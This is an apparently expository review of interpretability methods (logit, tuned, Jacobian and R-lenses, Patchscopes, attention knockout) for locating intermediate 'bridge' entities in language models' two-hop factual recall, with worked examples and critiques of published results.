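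Yang and colleagues built their prompt dataset, TwoHopFact, from well-known Wikidata entities. It contains 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer", each with a matching one-hop prompt. The largest type accounts for about 8% of the prompts. For each two-hop prompt, they randomly chose one replacement entity and one replacement relation from suitable candidates. They tested three sizes of Llama 2.

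| Model | Entity substitution: highest share | Relation substitution: highest share | Types above 0.8, entity | Types above 0.8, relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 18 of 52 | 21 of 52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 25 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 34 of 52 | 38 of 52 |

The highest share is the largest proportion of prompts, at any layer, on which the original scored higher. It exceeded 0.8 in eleven types for every model and both substitutions. One of these types asks for the president of the country with a given anthem. Its highest shares under entity substitution were 0.97, 0.92 and 1.0 for the three models in order of size, though it has only 38 prompts.

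The relation substitution results are good evidence that the models respond to the description as well as the title. The rise with model size is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues did not restrict the prompts to facts that each model had learned, and larger models may simply have learned the singers of more songs.

For Llama 2 7B, entity substitution peaks at layer 31, the last layer, where the lens gives the model's actual prediction for the token after the song title. No later layer could pass information from t1 to t2, so this peak cannot mark a first hop that the model goes on to use. Relation substitution peaks at layer 20, which leaves 11 layers in which attention could carry the information to t2.

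The test counts any increase, including one that moves "Stevie" from rank 20,000 to rank 15,000, so a share of 0.71 does not mean that the bridge entity was decodable by a top-$k$ criterion on 71% of prompts. A layer profile of these shares shows how consistently the description helps, but not how prominent the entity becomes.

The substitutions also don't rule out every simpler explanation. The replacement relations for songs include "a critic of" and "a rival of", and names may be less likely to follow these phrases than to follow "the singer of". Suppose the title "Superstition" adds 2 to the score of "Stevie", and the phrase "the singer of" adds 1 to the score of every singer's name. "Stevie" then scores 3 with the original prompt, 1 with "Thriller" as the title and 2 with "a plagiarist of" as the relation. The original prompt gives the highest score even though the model has not identified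 who sang the song.

A fourth prompt, "a plagiarist of 'Thriller'", would expose this. Let $S(r, e)$ be the score for "Stevie" with relation $r$ and song $e$, and compute

$$\begin{aligned}
&\left[S(\text{singer}, \text{Superstition}) - S(\text{plagiarist}, \text{Superstition})\right]\\
&\quad - \left[S(\text{singer}, \text{Thriller}) - S(\text{plagiarist}, \text{Thriller})\right].
\end{aligned}$$

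In the additive model this is $(3-2)-(1-0)=0$. A model that combines the relation with the title should give a positive value.

Other replacements may be too similar to the original. For capitals, one replacement is "the country which does not have" the city "as its capital", which contains nearly all the original words. A model that handles negation badly would recall the same country for both, so the test would underestimate the first hop.

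Yang and colleagues also tested whether the score measures something that can affect the model's output. They calculated whether moving the vector slightly in the direction that raises the score would make the model more likely to write "Stevie" after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition',". For most middle and late layers of Llama 2 7B, it would do so more often than chance. The direction that the lens reads can therefore affect whether the model writes the singer's name. They used a second intervention to test whether it also helps the model find his mother.

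### Where the readings can mislead

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent words in the same coordinates as the final layer. *interpreting GPT* points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, which would make the lens fail. Suppose the unembedding vectors for "John" and "the" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector (3, 0) then gives "John" a score of 3 and "the" a score of 0. Rotating it by 90 degrees gives (0, 3), which swaps the scores, but no information is lost because a later layer could rotate it back.

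The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 mostly avoids this. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours gradual change. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer.

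As a precaution, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, takes logit lens readings only from the last ten layers. Leaving out the early layers does not suit a search for bridge entities, because Biran and colleagues, using Patchscopes, found them at t1 mostly in those layers. If a bridge entity first appears in a late layer under the logit lens, that may just be the layer where the lens starts to work.

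Normalisation causes a different problem. Llama models use a version that divides the vector by its typical size:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $g$ is a list of learned weights, one per dimension, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. (A small constant that prevents division by zero is left out.) Imagine that the part of the vector pointing towards "John" would contribute 10 to its logit before the division. If the typical size is 2, the contribution is 5. If later layers add unrelated material and the size grows to 5, the contribution falls to 2. The lens then shows Lennon fading even though no layer has removed him.

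The lens reads only single tokens, so it can also miss a name. If the model represents a name as a whole, the score of the name's first token may not rise. Choosing bridge entities with distinctive first tokens does not solve this problem. Yang and colleagues list the reliance on first tokens as a limitation of their score.

Some tokens may score well just because they are common. Some models add a fixed bias to each token's logit that often follows the token's frequency, so Yang and colleagues left out the bias term. The effect of frequency also depends on the reading method. With the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, compared with 33% of its final predictions. With the logit lens, rarer tokens dominated the early layers instead, which they attribute to the lens failing to decode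 those layers, since rarer tokens make up most of the vocabulary. Comparing the score for "John" with the score for "Stevie" is therefore risky. Comparing the same token across prompts, as the substitutions do, is safer.

A poor rank does not show that the model lacks the information. *interpreting GPT* gave GPT-2 a text that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and later repeated the phrase up to the word "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but at the last position the word ranked poorly until the final few layers. The model still had access to the word because attention could copy it from earlier in the text. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that even a single vector may contain information that later layers rely on but that never reaches the top ranks.

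A good rank does not show that the model uses the entity. *PatchLens* warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the evidence from the lens as correlational. At t1, the end of "Imagine", "John" may rank highly as a guess about the next word, because training teaches the model to predict the next token at every position and texts often give a singer's name straight after a song title. The next word in the prompt is "is", and the model may answer the question without using that guess.

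## Readers that correct or replace the logit lens

The logit lens can misread a layer whose coordinates differ from those of the last one. A two-dimensional example shows how another reader could correct for this. Suppose the unembedding matrix reads "Lennon" along (1, 0) and "Ono" along (0, 1), so that each name's score is one coordinate of the vector. At a middle layer, the state at t1 is (0, 2). The later layers turn (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 0) into (0, 1), so their combined effect on the state is

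$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we ignore normalisation, the logit lens gives "Lennon" a score of 0 and "Ono" a score of 2, so a researcher might conclude that the model reached the answer without an intermediate step. A reader that applies the matrix first gives "Lennon" a score of 2 and "Ono" a score of 0.

The tuned lens, the Jacobian lens and the R-lens use different methods to estimate a matrix of this kind for every layer. Patchscopes doesn't use a matrix and instead has the model generate a description of the vector.

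### The tuned lens

The tuned lens gives each layer its own matrix $A_\ell$ and bias $b_\ell$:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_i^{\ell} + b_\ell)\right).$$

To train it, a researcher runs the model on ordinary text, reads each layer with this formula and compares the result with the model's final prediction $p_i^{L}$ at the same position. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match:

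$$D = \sum_w p_i^{L}(w)\,\log\frac{p_i^{L}(w)}{p_i^{\ell}(w)}.$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce $D$ and leaves the model's own weights alone.

This target is a poor fit for bridge entities. At t2 the final prediction is "Yoko Ono", so training rewards the tuned lens for giving her name as soon as the vector contains any hint of it, even if the model has only identified Lennon. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic observed this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For a question with Mars as the bridge entity and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the model to 100 at the top. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but at lower ranks. Their Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

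Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, and that the lens's advantage in predicting the output came from its bias. The bias is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about "Imagine". It may also explain why Gupta and colleagues saw so many common tokens at the first layer.

The tuned lens is still the best of these tools for estimating how early the model's final output becomes predictable. Gurnee and colleagues found that it matched the final prediction more closely than the other two lenses at every depth.

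### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens estimates what a small change in a vector would do to the model's later output. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. For a vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, it records how much each coordinate of the final residual stream at position $t'$ would move if one nudged each coordinate of the vector. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over many passages of text and many pairs of positions:

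$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_{t}^{\ell}}\right].$$

They then read a vector with

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_i^{\ell})\right).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

To compute $J_\ell$, one runs the model on a passage and then backpropagates from the top layer to get the derivatives, as in training. Each backward pass covers one dimension of the final residual stream, so a model with 4,096 dimensions needs 4,096 backward passes per passage, though the software can batch them. The default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, but a lens computed from only ten passages beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. The default lens also stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts.

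The average includes later positions ($t' > t$) because a model may recall something well before it needs to output it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in one of the commentaries Anthropic collected on the work. The model recalls basketball at "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". Similarly, in the running example, Lennon may matter at t1 even though the next word is "is".

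The averaging over passages also matters. In an invented example, let $x$ measure how strongly a state encodes Lennon. The later layers pass $x$ on as Lennon's score and retrieve his wife's name only when $x$ exceeds 1, giving Ono a score of $3\max(0, x-1)$. In 99 of 100 passages $x$ is 0, and in the other it is 2, which makes the final scores 2 for Lennon and 3 for Ono. The table compares three ways of replacing the later layers with a straight line.

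| Method | Slope for Lennon | Slope for Ono | Scores at $x=2$ | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a line to the final scores, much as the tuned lens does | 1 | 1.5 | 2 and 3 | Ono |
| Take the derivative in this one passage | 1 | 3 | 2 and 6 | Ono |
| Average the derivative over all 100 passages | 1 | 0.03 | 2 and 0.06 | Lennon |

A derivative from a single passage reflects both what the vector encodes and how later layers use it in that passage. Averaging over passages mostly removes the second part, because few other passages require the same lookup. But averaging can also make a reading less clear. If the later layers swapped the two coordinates of the opening example in half of all passages and left them unchanged in the other half, the average matrix would turn (0, 2) into (1, 1), a tie between Lennon and Ono.

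Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the input nor the output, and they counted a success if the word reached the top $k$ at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six kinds across a range of values of $k$. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions, the kind that matters most here, and much larger on misspelled words, rhymes, arithmetic and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the two kinds where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

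In the first third of the model, no two of the three lenses agreed, and their readings were mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 58, the Jacobian lens began to recover intermediate words that the logit lens usually missed. On the question about Mars, for example, the logit lens produced only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The Jacobian lens and the logit lens converged from about layer 62 to layer 92, and in the last few layers all three lenses gave the model's next token.

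To check whether the model uses what each lens reads, the experimenters removed the residual stream's component along the intermediate word's direction, as each lens defined it. On multi-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Swapping it for another entity's direction also changed the answer more often than the same swap with the other lenses.

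Like the logit lens, this lens reads single tokens, so "John" remains ambiguous, though Gurnee and colleagues describe an extension to longer names. It also measures how disposed the model is to output a word at some later point. A song title alone may create that disposition, so a high score for Lennon at t1 still needs to be checked with both of Yang and colleagues' substitutions. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce some false positives, and he considers it better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

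### A failed replication on GPT-2

Nanda's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages. By contrast, in an independent test on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small and medium, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers compared in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the one exception, the difference was a single rank.

The tester ran both lenses on 60 new prompts and recorded the rank each lens gave to the token the model would predict next. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked this token in the thousands, whereas the logit lens's median rank was never worse than 43. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 barely helped. A programming error seems unlikely, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the matrix was the identity, and its derivatives matched a numerical check.

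However, Gurnee and colleagues report that their own lens does badly on this measure, predicting the next token worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as an advantage, since a bridge entity is usually not the next token. The GPT-2 test did not look for bridge entities or other known intermediates, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

The tester also found that the Jacobian lens did worse at predicting the words one to five positions later, which is harder to dismiss because the lens's average covers later positions. In GPT-2 small, its log-probabilities for these words were lower by roughly 8 to 9, a factor of at least 3,000 in probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap mostly widened with distance. At the least, the lens's success on large models does not automatically carry over to small ones, so anyone using it on a small model should first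 test it on known intermediates in that model.

The same test shows how common tokens can distort a ranking. In GPT-2, each token has a fixed bias that both lenses add to its score, and this bias correlated at 0.66 with the log of the token's frequency. Subtracting the bias worsened the median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The comparison between the lenses came out the same, but much of the apparent success of both had come from favouring common tokens.

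A related attempt kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrix, and the trimmed lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. This result was misleading, because across all 60 prompts the trimmed lens ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces. Anyone comparing lenses by rank should therefore also read the tokens they return and check that they change with the prompt.

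### Reading filler tokens

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) subtract an average to deal with common tokens. They studied filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 10, which some models can use for extra computation between a question and its answer. One question asks for the last letter of the name of Haryana's capital, so the bridge entity is a city in India. Dots raised the accuracy of the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 on such questions from 61% to 70%.

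To find out what the model computed over the dots, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers. They subtracted each token's average probability at the same layer and position across all examples from its probability in each example, which removes tokens that score highly whatever the question. They then summed the remaining scores over all layers and positions and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens.

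The bridge entity was among the top two word tokens in 66.9% of the examples that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. Another language model, given the list of 50, guessed the bridge entity in 92.7% of them. When given a list from a different example, it succeeded only about 1% of the time, so the lists carry information about the particular question.

The judge's figure shows what a reader can infer from the whole list, including related words, rather than how prominently the hidden value appears in it. In a separate task with two hidden numbers, the judge named both in 82.3% of cases with the full list, but in only 36.4% when the experimenters removed every token that was not a number. Taking the two top numbers directly from the list gave 35.2%.

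Subtracting the average can also make the results worse. When the filler is counting, digits score highly in every example, so the subtraction also removes digits that belong to the hidden number. With the subtraction, one judge listed both numbers among its top ten guesses 79.1% of the time, down from 90.6%.

Brauer and colleagues also fitted a Jacobian lens to the 60-layer model for the two-number task, which asks for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. They compared the lenses on 244 examples that the model answered correctly, reading each value at the layer and position where it was most often the top-ranked integer.

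| Hidden value | Best layer | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 50 | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second number | 51 | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | 59 | 88.5% | 88.1% |

For each of the three values, both lenses had their best reading at the same layer and position. This is consistent with the Anthropic results, since all three layers are near the top of the model, where the two lenses tend to agree. It is weak evidence about which lens would show a value at an earlier layer, because a value can become readable many layers before its best reading.

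Brauer and colleagues counted only integers in their rankings because otherwise a number could have ranked near the top simply for being a number. Their Jacobian lens targets the final layer, and in DeepSeek V3 such a lens raises the scores of all number tokens together through the first two thirds of the network. A lens could in principle favour names in the same way, so the score for "Lennon" should be compared with the scores for other singers' names.

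### The R-lens

The R-lens (2026) is a modified Jacobian lens intended for early layers. Its developers suspected that errors build up as derivatives pass back through many layers, which would affect the early layers most. They kept the averaging and the final formula but changed three rules in the backward pass, borrowing from layer-wise relevance propagation. The forward pass is unchanged.

The changes concern steps where a derivative can misrepresent how much an input contributed:

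- Normalisation divides a vector by its size. Taking size to mean length, (0, 2) becomes (0, 1), and so does (0, 3), so the true derivative along this direction is zero. The R-lens treats the divisor as a fixed number, here 2, which gives a derivative of 1/2.
- The MLPs use a function such as $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Its true derivative is $\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. The R-lens treats $\sigma(z)$ as fixed and keeps only the first term. At $z = 2$ this gives 0.88 instead of 1.09.
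- The MLPs also multiply two branches, $a$ and $b$. If one multiplies each branch by its own derivative and adds the results, the total is $2ab$, twice the actual output. The R-lens halves both derivatives.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection, provides matched pairs of Jacobian lenses and R-lenses for eight models. In the developers' tests, the R-lens ranked known intermediate words in the top ten at more layers than the Jacobian lens, except in the smallest model of each of the two architectures tested. The advantage grew with model size. The R-lens also returned far fewer meaningless tokens in the early layers.

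Because of these changes, the matrix no longer measures the true effect of a small nudge, so the developers needed separate evidence that its directions affect the model's output. They took 30 multi-hop questions and removed the bridge entity's direction at the second-to-last token of the prompt, in either the first half of the layers or all of them, sampling eight answers per question before and after. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens's or the logit lens's. The exceptions were two of the smaller models, and only when the direction was removed from just the first half of the layers.

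The developers conclude that early layers contain readable concepts and that the Jacobian lens often fails to show them. The removal tests support this, although 30 questions is a small set. The result for the largest model may also somewhat overstate how well the modified lens works. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* calls a lens built with the same three rules a "sweep winner", meaning the best of several settings. If the developers chose that setting on the same questions they used for the comparison, the modified lens had an unfair advantage over the standard Jacobian lens.

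### Patchscopes

Patchscopes can return a whole name such as "John Lennon" instead of a single token. Biran and colleagues first run the two-hop query and save the vector at t1 from a source layer. They then run a second prompt, which starts with "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", describes Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in the same form, and ends with a lone "x". At a chosen target layer, they replace the vector at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue the text. If the saved vector encodes Lennon, the model should follow the pattern and write his name and a short description.

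They tried each source layer with every target layer and sampled three continuations for each pair. If any continuation named the bridge entity, they counted the entity as encoded at that source layer. By this test, the entity was encoded at t1 in at least one layer for 41% to 78% of queries, depending on the model and on whether its answer was correct.

Biran and colleagues argue that if the model can extract a name from a vector in this way, it can probably also extract it while answering the original query. But the name could appear in the output even if it was absent from the vector. Suppose the vector from layer 4 encodes only the song. If the experimenter inserts it at layer 4 of the second prompt, the model can still use all its later layers to recall the performer. Inserting the vector at an even earlier layer gives the model more layers to process it than it had in the original run.

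The results of Biran and colleagues do not rule this out. Vectors from late source layers yielded the bridge entity almost only when inserted after the final layer, which is roughly the same as projecting them directly. Vectors from early source layers yielded it even though it was not among the top tokens of a projection, so at least some further processing was needed. That processing might translate a name already in the vector or recall the name for the first time.

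The scoring rule can cause a similar error. A correct description of the song could read "Imagine is a song by John Lennon". If the experimenter searches the whole continuation for the bridge entity, this counts as a hit, even though the model has identified the vector as the song. It is safer to count only the name the model gives at the start. Running the procedure on a prompt that includes the title but doesn't ask for the performer would also show how often Lennon appears anyway.

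### False hits from repeated tries

With 32 target layers and three samples each, every source layer gets 96 chances to produce the bridge entity. If each try has a probability $q$ of naming it by mistake, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

$$1 - (1-q)^{96}.$$

For $q = 0.01$ this is about 62%. An experimenter who tests all 32 source layers makes 3,072 tries per query.

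| Error rate per try | False hit at a given source layer | False hit at any of 32 source layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 9% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 26% |

False hits also make the first layer look too early, because the search stops at the first success. Larger models are more prone to false hits. At an error rate of 1%, the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B would give a 91% chance of a false hit at each source layer.

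The published results suggest that the true error rate was well below 1%. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity at t1 in 41% of the queries that Llama 2 7B got wrong. Even if all of those hits were false, the error rate per try would be only about 0.02%, assuming the tries were independent. However, they are not fully independent, since they reuse the same vector at neighbouring layers. The errors could also cluster in queries about very famous people, whose names a model may produce with little prompting.

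Biran and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are approximate, but say that most of their experiments give lower bounds. Entities that the method misses do make the count too low, but false hits make it too high. An experimenter can measure false hits by searching the same continuations for the bridge entity of another query of the same type. If Stevie Wonder turns up in the continuations for "Imagine" 5% of the time, a 41% success rate for Lennon is strong evidence, but if he turns up 35% of the time, it is not.

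The lenses' success rates also depend on how many layers one reads. The comparison by Gurnee and colleagues is still fair, because all three lenses had the same number of chances.

### The first layer depends on the reader

The layer where an entity first appears can vary widely between readers. The R-lens developers published several examples, each read at the token in the left-hand column.

| Token read | Concept | R-lens | Jacobian lens |
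|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | Layer 4 | Not found |
| "Verona" | Italy | About layer 5 | Rank worse than 1,000 |

For the first prompt, "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the bridge entity "Japan" appears at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. Neither figure shows when the model resolves the first hop. At "sushi", the model has not yet read "originated", so "Japan" at layer 2 may only be an association with "sushi".

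The choice between Patchscopes and a direct projection matters in the same way. If Biran and colleagues had used only a direct projection, they might have concluded that the first hop happens in much later layers.

As an outside reference, the R-lens developers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a layer's vectors to distinguish ten concepts. They identified the earliest layer at which a probe was at least 99% accurate, and the R-lens came closer to that layer than the Jacobian lens did. They treat this layer as only a rough guide, since for landmarks the R-lens found the concept before the probe reached that accuracy. A probe also has an easier task, because it chooses among ten options while a lens ranks the whole vocabulary.

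The first layer at which an entity appears therefore means little without the reader, the threshold and the number of tries. Comparisons between entities need the same reader. If an experimenter looks for Lennon with the logit lens and for Ono with the R-lens, Ono may seem to come first only because the R-lens works at earlier layers. Repeating the measurement with a second reader can show whether the order of the entities stays the same even if the layer numbers change.

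### Comparing the readers

The costs in the table assume a model with 32 layers and $d$ dimensions.

| Reader | Preparation | Cost per vector | Output | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | One projection | Single tokens | Often misses entities in early layers |
| Tuned lens | Train a matrix and a bias for each layer | One matrix multiplication and one projection | Single tokens | Skips ahead to the final output; relies on its bias in early layers |
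| Jacobian lens | $d$ backward passes per passage, for about 10 to 1,000 passages | One matrix multiplication and one projection | Single tokens, with an extension to longer names | Noisy in roughly the first third of the model; can raise a whole class of tokens together |
| R-lens | As for the Jacobian lens, with altered derivatives | One matrix multiplication and one projection | Single tokens | Departs from the true derivative; may show associations before the prompt has stated the relation |
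| Patchscopes | Write a second prompt | Up to 96 generated continuations | Whole names and descriptions | May recall the entity during the second run; repeated tries produce false hits |

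## Blocking attention to find where information moves

Attention knockout tests whether information moves from one position to another. A lens can't show this on its own, because each reading describes only one vector. For example, a lens could find "John" at the end of the song title in layer 9 and at the last word in layer 15 even if the name didn't travel from one to the other.

### The mask and its arithmetic

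To block position $i$ from reading position $j$ over a set of layers $W$, the experimenter changes the causal mask before the softmax:

$$M_{ij}^{\ell,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \in W \text{ and every head } h.$$

For the running example, $i$ is t2 and $j$ is t1. The blocked weight becomes zero, so none of the heads in those layers can bring anything from "Imagine" to "is". The usual measure of the effect is the relative change in the answer's probability:

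$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}}.$$

If the probability of "Yoko Ono" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, $\Delta$ is −60%. Some studies instead generate text and check whether the answer has changed. This can miss a large effect, since after a fall from 0.9 to 0.55 the same answer is still the most likely. It can also exaggerate a small effect if the top two answers were nearly tied.

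The weights in a softmax always sum to one, so removing one source increases the others. Suppose a head at t2 gives a weight of 0.5 to "Imagine", 0.3 to "performer" and 0.2 to "spouse". After the block, the remaining weights are

$$\frac{0.3}{1-0.5} = 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.2}{1-0.5} = 0.4.$$

The head no longer takes in information from the song title, but it also takes in twice as much from the two relation words, and either change could disrupt the answer. This increase is larger when the blocked source has more weight. Blocking a source with a weight of 0.05 raises the other weights by about 5%, while blocking one with a weight of 0.9 multiplies them by ten.

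An experimenter can avoid this amplification by setting the weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.2. The weights then sum to only 0.5, so the head's output may be unusually small. If both ways of blocking attention damage the answer equally, the amplification probably isn't responsible.

### How one-hop facts reach the last position

In their 2023 study of one-hop facts, Geva and colleagues tested a 48-layer GPT-2 on 1,209 prompts and the 28-layer GPT-J on 1,199, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music" in "Beats Music is owned by") or the other words, which express the relation. They applied the block to nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, moving it up through the model to see how the effect varied by layer.

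Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered it by at most 35% to 45%, and this largest drop came at earlier layers. Based on these results and other experiments, Geva and colleagues proposed that the models recall a fact in three stages.

1. **Subject enrichment.** The early layers add related information to the vector at the subject's last token. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero at this token in GPT-2 cut the share of related words among its top readings by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.
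2. **Relation transfer.** Attention brings information about the relation to the last position.
3. **Attribute extraction.** In higher layers, attention at the last position reads the enriched subject and picks out the attribute that the relation calls for.

For the third stage, they counted how often the model's final answer was the top token of at least one attention update at the last position. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the subject reduced this from 68.2% to 30.2% of prompts. When the answer did top an update, its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000. So the heads were selecting the answer as they moved information, not just copying the subject's most prominent word.

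Later work supports parts of this account. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) ran a version of the experiment on Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are state-space models rather than transformers. Blocking the subject again caused a marked drop in the later-middle layers. The first stage may depend more on the model. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token in Qwen-based models.

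### Blocking the path from the song title

Biran and colleagues blocked t2 from reading t1 over windows of seven layers. Another test by Geva and colleagues makes it reasonable to block only t1 rather than the whole title. When the last position could read the subject's final token but none of its other tokens, GPT-2's prediction usually stayed the same. When the last position could read only an earlier subject token, the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

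Biran and colleagues took layers to carry critical information if blocking attention there made the model lose its correct answer to a two-hop query. They also looked for the bridge entity at t2 in two other ways, checking whether it was the top token in the projection of any attention or MLP update, and whether Patchscopes could recover it from the residual stream. Their published detection rates count a query if any of the three methods succeeded, so they are not success rates for knockout. The table shows these combined rates beside the rates for Patchscopes alone.

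| Model | Correct: any method | Correct: mean layer | Correct: Patchscopes alone | Incorrect: any method | Incorrect: mean layer | Incorrect: Patchscopes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.8% | 12.8 | 41% | 95.4% | 8.1 | 36% |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.9% | 15.5 | 34% | 71.1% | 17.0 | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.4% | 10.2 | 37% | 82.7% | 7.5 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.4% | 29.1 | 46% | 94.3% | 20.1 | 46% |
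| Pythia 6.9B | 96.5% | 11.9 | 75% | 95.0% | 8.1 | 67% |
| Pythia 12B | 94.2% | 11.2 | 66% | 93.8% | 9.3 | 42% |

The mean layer is the average of the first layer at which any method detected a transfer. Subtracting the Patchscopes rate from the combined rate gives the share of queries where knockout or projection detected a transfer that Patchscopes missed. Among correct queries, this share ranges from 21% (Pythia 6.9B) to 48% (Llama 2 13B). The rate for knockout by itself could be lower than this or much higher, depending on how much the three methods' detections overlap.

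The two groups are also hard to compare. When the model's original answer was wrong, a block couldn't remove a correct answer, so Biran and colleagues counted any change in the generated text as a hit. A change from "Paul McCartney" to "Ringo Starr" counted, and so did a small change of wording after the same name. This looser test will tend to find more hits and to find the first one earlier.

Biran and colleagues observe that information generally seems to propagate earlier in the incorrect cases, and the mean layer is lower for the incorrect group in five of the six models. But some or all of this difference could come from the looser test. A fairer comparison would measure the same quantity in both groups, such as the change in the probability of the model's original answer.

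### How many layers to block

Blocking a single layer may have no effect, because attention can move the same information again at another layer. Suppose attention carries Lennon's name from t1 to t2 at layer 12 and again at layer 16, and either copy is enough for a correct answer. No single-layer block will change the answer. A seven-layer block will change it only if it covers both layers, so it must be centred on layer 13, 14 or 15. The layer profile then peaks at those three layers, although attention moved the name only at layers 12 and 16.

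Wide blocks also make it harder to locate a single transfer. If all the information moves at layer 14, any seven-layer block centred between layers 11 and 17 disrupts the transfer. Moving the block one layer at a time does not solve this. Labelling seven-layer blocks by their first layer instead of their centre also makes the reported layer numbers three lower.

Geva and colleagues repeated their experiment with blocks of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. In most cases, the relation again moved before the subject, and the effects grew with the width. The exception was GPT-2 with single-layer blocks, where blocking the relation words made no significant difference. They suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), a study of multimodal models, used three-layer blocks and reports that its results held for other widths.

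A fixed width also covers a different share of each model. Seven layers are 22% of the depth of Llama 2 7B but only 9% of Llama 3 70B, so a weaker effect in the larger model could mean that more of the transfer took place outside the block. One remedy is to scale the width with the model's depth, as Geva and colleagues roughly did with 19% for GPT-2 and 18% for GPT-J. Another is to add a run that blocks the connection at every layer, as *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) does alongside its four-layer blocks. If the answer stays intact even when every layer is blocked, we can't use a narrow block's lack of effect to infer at which layers the transfer happens.

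### The first token and other controls

Transformers often direct much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, describes this pattern, called an attention sink, and notes that the token is often a special start-of-text marker. Blocking attention to the first token in such cases greatly increases the weights on all other tokens, so it can harm a prediction even if the first token holds nothing relevant.

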